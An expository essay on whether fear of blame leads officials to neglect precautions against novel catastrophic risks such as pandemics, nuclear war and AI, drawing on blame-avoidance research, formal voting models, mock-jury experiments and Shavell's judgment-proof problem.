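# Whether Blame for Novel Catastrophic Risks Favors Inaction

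## The argument that blame favors waiting, and the reply to it

Public officials and company leaders sometimes have to decide whether to act against a danger that has not yet caused harm, knowing that others will judge them afterwards. Writers on politics, psychology and economics disagree about how that knowledge affects the decision. Some argue that the prospect of blame makes leaders wait, because everyone can see the burdens of a precaution and nobody can see the disaster it prevented. Others reply that waiting is dangerous for leaders too, because ignoring a sound warning would ruin them.

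The disagreement matters most for novel catastrophic risks, which are possible disasters on a very large scale with no close precedent for estimating their likelihood or judging those responsible. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, uses "catastrophic" only for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. His examples include pandemics, nuclear war, biological weapons and artificial intelligence.

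Suppose scientific advisers tell an official that there is a 5% chance of a disaster unlike any on record. The official can order a precaution that would prevent it, but this would close an industry for a year and put thousands of people out of work.

If the official gives the order and no disaster appears, the public has seen a false alarm: costly action against a danger that then does not appear, whether or not it was ever real. The term covers both a precaution that nobody needed and one that worked without leaving a trace, because onlookers usually cannot tell them apart. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, has a similar definition. If the official fails to act and the danger then causes the harm, that is a miss. (The Center's "near miss" is something else, an event that came without a warning and could have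 done harm but did not.)

Blame means any penalty a person suffers for a decision they made, such as dismissal, electoral defeat, prosecution or loss of reputation. It depends on attribution, which means tracing a harm or a cost to a particular person's decision. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between what officeholders do in advance to avoid blame and what they do once they are blamed. The dispute about waiting concerns what they do in advance.

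Doing nothing can be cautious or reckless, depending on the default, which is what happens if the decision-maker does not act. In the example, the industry keeps running by default, and any danger remains. A new drug, by contrast, stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

### Why blame might favor waiting

The inaction argument is the claim that early action brings more expected blame than waiting, so decision-makers wait. It has five premises:

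1. The costs of acting come now, fall on people who know what they have lost, and follow from an order with one person's name on it.
2. Successful prevention looks like a precaution that nobody needed, so it earns little or no credit.
3. A miss may come late, when the person who waited has left office.
4. Even a prompt miss may not lead back to anyone in particular. Many people may share the responsibility, the public may accept that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, or the disaster may leave no one to do the judging.
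5. Decision-makers care enough about blame for these differences to sway them.

The best-known illustration of uncredited prevention is a thought experiment by Taleb (2007). In "On the Plumage of Birds", the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he imagines a legislator who forces every airline to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors by September 10, 2001. The law stops the next day's attacks, but nobody ever learns this. Airlines resent the expense and pilots the nuisance, and voters may well throw the legislator out. The story shows how the premise could hold, but it assumes that no trace of the plot ever comes to light.

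Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, apply similar reasoning to New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. They write that most experts thought the danger great enough to justify better levees. But based on the historical record, the chance of a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, was only 2.4% in any four-year period, so an official who left the levees alone could expect to reach the next election before any storm exposed the choice. Benoît and Dubra call this a rational bet for the government but a poor one for the public. They base this on the odds, not on any record of what officials were thinking. Their argument also applies less well to the Army Corps of Engineers, which designed the levees and did not respond to warnings that the standard was too low, because the Corps does not stand for election.

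Inaction is even safer for a leader when the disaster is far off. Phillips-Robins reports a common view among political scientists that voters will not reward a politician for spending money today to guard against a disaster 50 years away, so a rational leader leaves the problem to a successor.

On shared responsibility, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, sort catastrophes by whether a few parties or many could have prevented them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, blame could settle on BP, which was in charge and could have insisted that its contractors be more careful. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, Viscusi and Zeckhauser find that dozens of parties behaved poorly or failed to do their jobs. An official who is one of dozens at fault can hope to receive little or no blame.

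The least controversial premise is that politicians care about blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that they want to avoid blame more than they want to claim credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. This helps explain why quiet prevention brings politicians so little benefit. But it does not by itself favor waiting, because a disaster is also a loss, and a much bigger one than the cost of most precautions.

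### Why waiting might be dangerous too

The accountability reply starts from that last point. It holds that a major miss brings punishment heavy enough to make waiting dangerous for the decision-maker, as the dismissals that follow some disasters suggest. It too has premises:

1. A major miss leaves victims, and the anger at whoever could have protected them far exceeds the resentment that a false alarm provokes.
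2. After the event the danger looks more obvious than it did before, so the excuse that nobody could have known tends to fail.
3. Warnings leave memos, minutes and briefings behind them, and these lead investigators to the people who received them.
4. Decision-makers foresee all this and protect themselves by acting.

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, tested how the likelihood of a terrorist attack relates to blame for failing to prevent it. They asked 111 Princeton students to rate, from 0 to 6, how much they would blame the government for not preventing various attacks. The average rating was 3.5 for an attack with a hijacked airliner and 2.9 for one with a truck bomb, although the students thought the truck bomb more likely and the number of deaths was the same. In a later study of 180 adults, they showed some participants a ranking of twelve attacks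 by likelihood and told them that risk experts had drawn it up. Those participants gave the likelier attacks a higher budget priority, but the ranking had no detectable effect on blame.

On this evidence, an official who argues after a disaster that it had been unlikely should expect little leniency. But the attacks were imaginary, each group in the later study had only about 18 people, and terrorism was a familiar danger to Americans after 2001.

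The excuse that a disaster was unforeseeable also does poorly in a mock trial. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students recordings about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator through the winter in case ice and debris dammed the river. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city decided. The rest heard parallel evidence at a trial, after the city had chosen not to pay for the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups had to apply Judge Learned Hand's rule, which American courts use and which requires a party to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the harm's probability.

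Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of the mock jurors thought the city should have done so. The judge warned some of the jurors about hindsight, but this made no significant difference. Still, more than two in five jurors did not blame the city. They were also judging a city over an ordinary hazard, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have punished the person who chose to save the money.

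Taleb (2004) wrote *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* while the commission on the September 11 attacks was holding its hearings. He warned that inquiries tend to find too much negligence in hindsight, which supports the accountability reply. But he also complained that it is hard to reward people for preventing a chain of bad events, which supports the argument that blame favors waiting.

Some officials do seem to protect themselves by acting. In WYSO's radio report *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public for Worst* (2011), shortly after a hurricane in August 2011, McGraw said that people are less outraged when officials describe the worst case and the storm falls short than when officials say it is safe to stay and the storm destroys their houses. But issuing a warning is much easier for an official than ordering an industry to close, so blame could favor strong warnings and still discourage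 expensive precautions.

### A simple inequality

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose $10 worth of work when they run to the hill, a response costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%, even though up to nine in ten calls may be false.

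The same arithmetic works for blame. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *F* the blame for acting when nothing visible follows, *M* the blame for a miss, and *s* the chance that this blame reaches the decision-maker. Assume that the precaution works and that successful prevention earns no credit. The official then faces these penalties:

| | The danger is not real | The danger is real |
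|---|---|---|
| The official acts | *F* | *F* |
| The official waits | 0 | *M*, with chance *s* |

Acting costs *F* whatever happens, just as the villagers lose their hour whether or not there is a wolf. Waiting costs *p* × *s* × *M* on average. A person who only minimizes blame therefore acts when

*p* × *s* × *M* > *F*.

If *p* = 5% and blame is certain to follow a miss (*s* = 1), *M* must exceed 20 times *F*. If the chance of blame is only 0.3, *M* must exceed about 67 times *F*. At *p* = 50%, these multiples fall to 2 and about 7.

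Dropping the assumption about credit changes the result only slightly if the public merely forgives the cost of a justified precaution. If a real danger always shows itself, so that the public can see the precaution was justified, the official suffers *F* in 95% of cases instead of all of them. The multiple then falls only from 20 to 19 (with *s* = 1). For unlikely dangers, vindication is too rare to matter much unless it also brings a large reward.

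The official's threshold also doesn't have to match the public's. If a precaution costs $10 billion and would avert $1 trillion in harm, the public gains from it whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. But an official can lose a job only once, however large the disaster. If a miss is certain to bring blame, but only ten times as much as a false alarm, the official will wait until the chance exceeds 10%. At 5%, the official would wait even though the public would gain from acting. If a miss brought 200 times as much blame as a false alarm, the official would act at anything above 0.5%, which is too soon because the public gains only above 1%.

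The two sides disagree mainly about *s* and *M*. Defenders of the inaction argument expect *s* to be small, because time, shared responsibility or the disaster itself will shield the person who waited. Defenders of the reply expect the paper trail to keep *s* high and victims' anger to make *M* very large. In studies by McGraw and colleagues, *M* did not shrink along with *p*, which helps the reply. If the public accepted low probability as an excuse, *M* would shrink too, and officials would have two reasons to neglect unlikely dangers.

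The size of *F* is also disputed. The reply works only if people forgive false alarms, and McGraw's remarks about hurricanes suggest that they often do. But people have some reason to resent them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider it prudent to evacuate a barrier island when the chance of a disastrous hurricane is 5%, even though nineteen in twenty such evacuations would be needless, and they expect residents to grow complacent, which can lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes in the United States cause more deaths and injuries where false alarms are more common, and that a rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio is associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

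People can dispute even the probability *p* when a danger has no precedent. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think that assigning probabilities to such catastrophes is misleading. Phillips-Robins answers that anyone who has to choose is acting on some probability, stated or not. The disagreement is useful to an official worried about blame, because if the official doesn't act and the catastrophe happens, the official can cite the experts who thought it unlikely.

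### Three versions of the claim

Hurricane warnings seem to be a clear class of cases in which blame pushes officials to act. One such class would be enough to refute people who say that blame favors inaction, if they mean that it always does.

A more modest claim is that blame favors inaction under specific conditions. The inequality suggests four. The default leaves the danger in place, successful prevention goes unseen, and losses from acting can be traced to one person while harm from waiting may not be. The penalty for a miss is also not large enough, relative to the penalty for a false alarm, to offset the low odds of the danger. Someone who holds this view has to check these conditions for each kind of decision.

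Blame may also have no general direction. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe how critics faulted American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the dots before September 11, 2001, and then for connecting too many when they judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency lowers its threshold for raising the alarm after a miss and raises it again after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. On this account, *F* and *M* depend on which mistake people remember best. Nobody has yet made a mistake about a novel risk, so officials and the public may rely on one they remember from whatever danger seems most similar.

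Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the question. Formal models can show which conditions would make a self-interested official wait, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments can test whether people fear blame for warning about an unlikely danger, though the participants' careers are not at stake. Elections and surveys show how far voters reward prevention, mostly for hazards that recur. Career records come closest to measuring *F*, *M* and *s*, if researchers count punished false alarms as well as famous misses. No such record can exist for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, so the case there rests on argument alone. Researchers can compare decisions with opposite defaults by studying drug regulators and financial supervisors. COVID-19 shows how the public judged governments that acted at different times against the same new threat.

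## Formal models of how officials are judged for prevention

The inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F* takes the penalties for a false alarm and a miss as given. Economists and political scientists have built models that derive these penalties from how voters reason.

In a typical model, an official knows something that voters do not, such as how likely a disaster is or who would profit from preventing it. Voters later see some of what happened, but not all of it. They then decide whether to keep the official or take a replacement who, as far as they know, is average. (In some models a superior or a future employer does the judging.)

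Modelers usually assume that voters are rational, meaning they draw correct conclusions from what they can see. They then look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which neither the official nor the voters could gain by changing what they do if the other side did not change. If officials do too little prevention even in such a model, short-sighted or ignorant voters cannot be the whole explanation for poor prevention, and educating voters might not fix it.

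### Doubts about motives

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, assume that politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In the resulting equilibrium, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for the public, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

A hypothetical town shows how this could be rational. Everyone knows that a $10 million flood wall would prevent $15 million in expected damage. One in five mayors is self-serving and would steer the contract to friends, while the rest are public-spirited. Voters can see whether a mayor builds the wall, but they can't see the mayor's motive.

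1. Suppose voters expect mayors not to build. Every mayor would like the town to have the wall, but a self-serving mayor would also profit from the contract and is therefore more willing to risk losing office for it.
2. If a mayor builds anyway, voters suspect the motive. If self-serving mayors are five times as likely as public-spirited ones to take the risk, there is a 56% chance that this mayor is self-serving.
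3. For a new mayor the chance is only 20%, so voters replace the one who built. They may be glad to have the wall, but they are voting on who will handle the town's money next.
4. Mayors foresee this. Those who value office more than the wall leave it unbuilt, and voters have no reason to replace them, because doing nothing is what they expect of any mayor.

The inaction argument holds that successful prevention earns little credit. In this model the official fares worse, because voters hold prevention against the official even though they know it is worthwhile. Evidence that the wall works would not help, since nobody doubts that it does. The mayor needs voters to trust the motive for building it. If an independent body awarded the contract, so that no mayor could profit, building the wall would no longer be suspicious.

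The mayor's choice also depends on what voters expect. If they expected every mayor to build the wall, a mayor who built it would look no worse than any other, and so would build it.

### Doubts about competence

Voters who trust an official's motives may still be unsure of the official's competence. In a model by Benoît and Dubra, an official privately receives evidence about whether the risk of a disaster is high or low. The evidence is accurate if the official is competent and uninformative otherwise. Voters hear the official's announcement, see whether a disaster follows, and revise their opinion of the official's competence.

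Suppose the risk of a disaster during one term is either 5% or 30%, and an official who is sure of being competent has evidence that it is 30%. If voters take announcements at face value, announcing the high risk will make the official look competent only if the disaster strikes, which is 30% likely. Announcing the low risk gives the same official a 70% chance of looking competent. An official who cares only about re-election will therefore play down the danger, even if a 30% risk is ample reason to prepare.

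In the one-term version of the model, officials understate the risk whenever the higher of the two risks is below 50%. If voters treat spending as a sign of what the official believes, the official also spends too little. Fully rational voters expect the understatement and ignore the announcements, so they never benefit from the official's evidence. When even the lower risk is above 50%, officials have a reason to exaggerate instead.

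Benoît and Dubra find that long terms can restore honesty if officials' evidence is reliable enough, because the number of disasters over many years shows who was right. But this remedy works only for dangers that recur. They treat an outbreak of avian flu as something that either happens once or does not, and a novel catastrophe is similar. Voters could also promise to re-elect officials whatever happens, but this would remove officials' reason to investigate dangers as well as their reason to hide bad news.

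Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, compare false alarms with misses. In their model, an official can prevent a disaster completely, and voters may then never learn whether the danger was real. They give the example of a floodgate. If it holds back all the water, nobody can tell whether there would have been a flood, but if a harmless amount gets past, everyone can see that the gate was needed.

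Let *p* be the chance of disaster as a competent official sees it, and *y* the chance that voters never learn whether a precaution was needed. Some voters judge only whether the decision looks right on election day. They remove an official who waited if the disaster strikes, and one who acted if it turns out there was no danger. If they never learn whether the precaution was needed, they keep an official who acted, because they know competent officials act only when the danger is serious enough.

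An official who acts then keeps the job with a chance of *y* + (1 − *y*) × *p*, and one who waits keeps it with a chance of 1 − *p*. Acting is safer when

*p* > (1 − *y*) / (2 − *y*).

Without the benefit of the doubt, the official who acts keeps the job only if voters learn that the danger was real. The threshold then becomes 1 / (2 − *y*).

| Chance that voters never learn whether the precaution was needed | Official acts above this risk, with the benefit of the doubt | Official acts above this risk, without it |
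|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the middle column, hidden success makes acting safer, which contradicts a premise of the inaction argument. Taleb's legislator loses office because nobody learns that the cockpit doors stopped an attack. In this model, however, an official who acts cannot be caught in a mistake, while one who waits can. Taleb's result returns if voters start out against acting, meaning they want precautions only when the danger is well above average. Such voters may not give an official who acts the benefit of the doubt when they cannot tell whether the precaution was needed, and the right-hand column then applies.

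Visible proof that prevention worked is only a partial remedy, because the openness that protects officials whose precautions were needed also exposes false alarms. If voters always learn whether the threat was real, an official waits until the risk reaches 50%, because voters remove officials for an exposed false alarm just as surely as for a disaster. Voters would want action much sooner if the precaution cost only 2% of the damage it would prevent. To close that gap, they would have to forgive false alarms that were reasonable at the time.

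More sophisticated voters can make outcomes worse. Suppose voters also judge competence by an official's decisions, and re-elect only officials who seem at least as competent as a challenger. In this model, incompetent officials know only the average risk, so they always make the same choice. If they always act, acting becomes a sign of incompetence, because competent officials act only against serious dangers. Voters then remove officials who act, and soon nobody does. If incompetent officials always wait, waiting becomes the sign of incompetence instead.

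Fishman and Klunover prove that, in equilibrium, either every official always acts or every official always waits, and either way competent officials ignore what they know. In this model, rational voters can therefore discourage prevention, but they can equally well lead officials to take precautions against everything. When voters have no prior leaning for or against precautions, they do better if they judge only the decision and don't try to infer competence from it.

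### Preparation that voters cannot see

Voters cannot see much of what officials do to prepare for a crisis, such as building stockpiles or writing emergency plans. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden (2015) model a policymaker whose ability and actions are both hidden. Voters see only the outcome, judge the policymaker's ability from it, and decide whether to keep the policymaker in office. If a crisis could be catastrophic, the public is better off when the policymaker prepares for it. But if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker instead works on things that benefit the public when no crisis comes.

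Suppose an official has time for only one project. Improving everyday services would raise the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points if no crisis occurs that term, while preparing for a crisis would raise it by 90 points if one does. If the chance of a crisis is 1%, services raise the chance of re-election by 9.9 points on average and preparation raises it by 0.9. Preparation is the better choice for the official only when a crisis is more than 10% likely.

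An official can lose a job only once, so a deadlier crisis would not change this calculation. This is a problem for the accountability reply, because an official who fully expects to lose office after failing to prevent a crisis can still neglect the danger. The crisis will probably not come during that official's term, while everyday results are always visible.

In Fox and Van Weelden's model, the distortion arises when a policymaker wants to stay in office and voters cannot observe what the policymaker does. Publishing inspections of emergency stockpiles, for instance, would weaken the distortion by letting voters reward the preparation itself. It would do little for the mayor with the flood wall, because voters can already see that spending and distrust it.

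### Complaints from one side

Officials may also avoid a decision because it would provoke someone who can embarrass them. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models this with the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. A commissioner wants to make good decisions but also cares about their reputation among peers and future employers. The commissioner should open a review and cut a utility's rates if its costs have fallen, and otherwise leave the rates alone.

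Only the utility knows its costs for certain. The commissioner has an estimate. Commissioners know how good they are at estimating, but employers do not. The utility never wants a rate cut, so it threatens to publicize the mistake if a commissioner wrongly opens a review, and keeps quiet if a commissioner wrongly leaves its rates alone. Leaver calls this threat "squawk on tough".

Suppose half of all commissioners are able and read the costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. If all of them follow their estimates, Leaver's formulas give these results:

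- After a review that proves justified, employers think there is a 60% chance that the commissioner is able.
- After a review that proves mistaken, they put the chance at 20%.
- If there is no review, they learn nothing and stay at 50%.

An able commissioner who believes that costs have fallen can expect an average rating of 56% from opening a review, which is better than 50%. A less able one can expect only 44%. If reputation matters enough to them, less able commissioners will sometimes leave the rates alone even when their evidence suggests that costs have fallen. They don't always do this, because then only able commissioners would open reviews, and any commissioner could look able by opening one.

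The bias toward doing nothing depends on one-sided publicity and disappears if all mistakes come to light, or if none do. If someone publicized only the mistakes that favored the utility, less able commissioners would become too tough instead. Drug regulators also face pressure to be too tough because, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the public blames them for approving harmful drugs but cannot count the patients denied useful ones.

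Leaver proposes giving the other side a voice, for example by subsidizing consumer forums, and having independent auditors publicize good decisions as well as mistakes. She notes that consumer and environmental groups may find it hard to organize. The people whom a precaution would protect from a future disaster are probably in an even weaker position, because most of them do not know they would benefit, while the industry knows it would have to pay.

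Leaver tested the model on 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so she expected them to worry more about their reputations and to open fewer reviews when costs were falling. A rival theory, regulatory capture, holds that companies win regulators over with favors. It predicts fewer reviews from commissioners with long terms, because corrupt relationships have more time to develop.

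The data fit Leaver's prediction. Lengthening the term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. In the published version, Leaver (2009) also finds results that fit her model and reject capture.

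Another possible explanation is that commissioners with longer terms are more experienced and find reviews easier. Leaver cannot rule this out, but she notes that in states that shortened terms, the share of utilities under review fell by about 20 percentage points right after the change, before commissioners had lost any experience. The records also do not consistently show whether the commission or the utility asked for a review, but the lower bills suggest that the extra reviews were not mainly requested by utilities seeking higher rates.

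Leaver's study is good evidence that officials avoid decisions that draw complaints, but it concerns electricity prices. A commissioner who wrongly leaves rates alone can expect nobody to notice, whereas a disaster may expose an official who ignored a warning. Leaver's model therefore applies best to dangers whose harm is slow or hard to trace. When a disaster would be sudden and obvious, doing nothing is much less likely to hide a mistake, and taking a precaution may hide it better if nobody can check whether the precaution was needed.

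### The size of the bias

These models show that officials can neglect prevention even when everyone involved is rational, but they cannot show how often this happens or how much it reduces prevention. In Fishman and Klunover's model, the risk at which an official acts can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on two quantities that nobody can work out from theory: how often the truth comes out, and what voters assume when it does not.

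Whether career worries make people cautious depends on the details of the model. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) proves that they do not produce general caution if the safe choice reveals nothing about ability and the results of risky choices are equally visible whether they succeed or fail. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), by contrast, career worries suppress some worthwhile risky advice because safe advice reveals nothing about ability. Waiting is not always safe in the sense of revealing nothing about ability, since a disaster can show that it was a mistake.

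Gailmard and Patty point out that their equilibrium matches major patterns in research on voting and disaster prevention, including studies in which voters reward relief spending but not preparedness. But a model can fit these patterns even if something else causes them, and the patterns themselves are disputed. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which uses new measures of public opinion, finds strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. If that support carries over into elections, voters may punish prevention less often than the equilibrium implies.

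## Catastrophes that leave no one to hold responsible

Formal models of blame assume that somebody will be left to judge the official afterwards, but some disasters would leave nobody. In the inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F*, the chance *s* that blame reaches the official would then be zero, and no penalty *M*, however heavy, could make waiting dangerous for the official. This is the strongest premise of the inaction argument, because wiser voters or better inquiries couldn't fix the problem.

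### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

The "tragedy of the commons" is a well-known problem in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking too much and together ruin it. Societies often learn to prevent this, since everyone can see the fish getting scarcer. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different problem, the mismanagement of catastrophes so rare that nobody learns from experience. He names three sources of neglect:

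- Unavailability: people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of a catastrophe that has never happened.
- Mass numbing: people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims.
- Underdeterrence: penalties cannot reach the people responsible, or are too small to deter them.

Only underdeterrence is directly about blame, but mass numbing matters to the accountability reply, which relies on victims' anger making *M* very large. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites an experiment in which participants judged a war with eight times as many deaths as another to be only twice as large. If anger at officials followed the same pattern, a disaster with 512 times as many deaths would bring only eight times as much blame.

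Unavailability can't be the whole explanation, because it would lead people to think human extinction almost impossible, and they don't. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction is this century. The median answers were 5% and 15%. But the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. In another survey, 251 Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

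Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds by asking some participants in a third American sample to give a threshold for a danger that could kill everyone in a city of a million people before giving one for human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and everyday issues. A politician who neglects an extinction risk may therefore be doing what most voters want, even if those voters think the risk is real.

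People sometimes overreact to rare dangers rather than neglect them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people take excessive precautions when examples come easily to mind. Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, also cited research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks. A lack of easily recalled examples therefore predicts neglect mainly before the first disaster of a given kind.

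Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that nobody can learn from them, not that they are uncertain. This also weakens blame, which works partly by example. An official who sees a colleague dismissed for ignoring a flood warning will probably read the next warning more carefully, but officials have no such example for a catastrophe that has never happened.

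For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy. Several thought that governance would improve only after a sizable disaster. The group was small and recruited through personal contacts, but their impressions fit Wiener's account.

### When the harm exceeds any possible penalty

Penalties can also fail to deter even when everyone survives and the courts work perfectly. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

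Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Suppose an accident would cost $5 billion and has a 1% chance of happening over the plant's life. The expected harm is $50 million, but the utility expects to pay only $1 million. A safety system that halves the risk would save the public $25 million on average and the utility $500,000, so the utility won't buy the system if it costs $2 million.

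Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule excuses anyone who took proper care. If the safety system cost only $800,000, the utility would still refuse it under strict liability, because buying it would save only $500,000. Under a negligence rule, if courts count the system as proper care, buying it would remove the whole expected payment of $1 million, so the utility would buy it at $800,000 but would still refuse it at $2 million.

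Insurance could help, since an insurer that had to cover the full loss would charge more for a dangerous plant. But parties with few assets have little reason to buy it. The person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses they would never have to pay themselves. Shavell (2005) therefore considers requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets before taking part in a dangerous activity.

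An official's career limits what the official can lose, as the $100 million does for the utility. No official could hold enough assets to cover a pandemic, so Shavell's later remedy is of little use here. The negligence rule is more promising. Officials would have more reason to take reasonable precautions if the public fully excused those who had taken them than if it dismissed whoever was in office when disaster struck.

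A limited penalty also makes one big disaster less worrying to an official than many small ones. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000, so both kill an average of 100 people a year. An official who ignores the regular deaths will face grieving families every year, but one who ignores the rare disaster has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without it happening. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, a paper by Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that society may protect people less well against unlikely catastrophes than against small, frequent dangers, partly because decision-makers have rational incentives to neglect low probabilities.

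### Four ways blame can fail

A utility that cannot pay its whole debt still loses everything it has, but in other cases the people responsible are never blamed and so lose nothing.

| How blame fails | What is missing | Does it require extinction? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | Anyone to do the judging | Yes | An asteroid impact that kills everyone |
| Institutions stop working | Courts, elections or inquiries that can impose a penalty | No | A large nuclear war |
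| Many people share responsibility over many years | A link from the harm to one person's decision | No | Climate change |
| The event seems unforeseeable | A reason to think that the decision-maker should have known | No | An attack of a kind that nobody had imagined |

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that a disaster well short of extinction can make lawsuits useless if it stops the legal system from functioning. Weil is concerned with damages, but blame extends beyond them. Survivors may still be angry, and a leader without police protection might have more to fear from them than from a judge. The collapse of institutions therefore makes blame less predictable but does not always remove it.

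Climate change shows how responsibility can be too widely shared. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes a comparison of climate change to a workplace dispute in which nobody takes responsibility because everyone is implicated. Responsibility can also be spread over time. Rendall thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At 1% a year, the chance is about 4% in a four-year term but 63% over a century. Twenty-five successive governments could each rely on nuclear deterrence, with good odds of leaving office in peace. If war came, survivors might well blame the leader who launched the missiles, but they would have trouble deciding whom to blame among all those who had kept the policy going.

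The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the event is the weakest of these protections. After September 11, 2001, "failure of imagination" became a well-known explanation for the missed warnings, but Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors, judging after a flood, often thought it had been foreseeable when people judging beforehand did not. Rendall describes nuclear war as a "predictable surprise", the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins' term for a disaster that surprises decision-makers who had all the information they needed to foresee it. Written warnings, which already exist for AI, make the excuse harder to use, though it works better when experts disagreed about the danger beforehand.

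An official escapes blame if any of these things happens, so *s* is the chance that none of them does. Suppose that, if the danger proves real, there is a 95% chance that people survive, an 80% chance that institutions then still work, a 40% chance that investigators trace the failure to the official, and a 70% chance that the public rejects the excuse. Multiplying these invented figures gives an *s* of about 21%. If the danger has a 5% chance of being real, the official will act only if the blame for a miss is more than 94 times the blame for a false alarm.

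Removing the possibility of extinction lowers that multiple only from 94 to 89. If investigators were certain to trace the failure to the official, the multiple would fall to 38. For a danger with many possible outcomes, shared responsibility can protect officials far more than the small chance that nobody survives. But if the disaster would certainly kill everyone, *s* is zero and the other three figures don't matter.

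### Self-preservation as a substitute for blame

A leader who expects to die in a disaster has a reason to prevent it, whether or not anyone would be left to assign blame. Let *D* be how bad that death would be for the leader, measured on the same scale as the blame *F* for a false alarm. If the disaster would kill everyone and the precaution would certainly prevent it, a self-interested leader acts when

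*p* × *D* > *F*.

At a risk of 5%, this requires only that dying be more than 20 times as bad as the penalty for a false alarm. Many people would probably say that it is, at least if the penalty is losing a job. So we cannot argue for inaction by simply assuming that leaders have nothing to lose when *s* is zero.

But the leader may not be able to remove all of the danger. If one country or company stops and others carry on, the risk might fall only from 5% to 4.5%. Dying would then have to be more than 200 times as bad as the penalty. A leader's own death is also a far smaller harm than the harm to everyone else. Weil says in the interview with AXRP that a person who destroys the world dies too, but does not feel this in proportion to the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilization. Fear of death may therefore prevent gross recklessness but still leave a leader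 willing to take risks that the public would reject.

Surveys suggest that fear of nuclear war often does not lead to action. Rendall quotes the psychologist Susan Fiske, who wrote in 1987 that Americans were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. In one survey of University of New Hampshire students, 44% put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. More than half were involved in social or political causes, but only 12% were involved in anything related to the nuclear arms race. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important danger, the most common explanation was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

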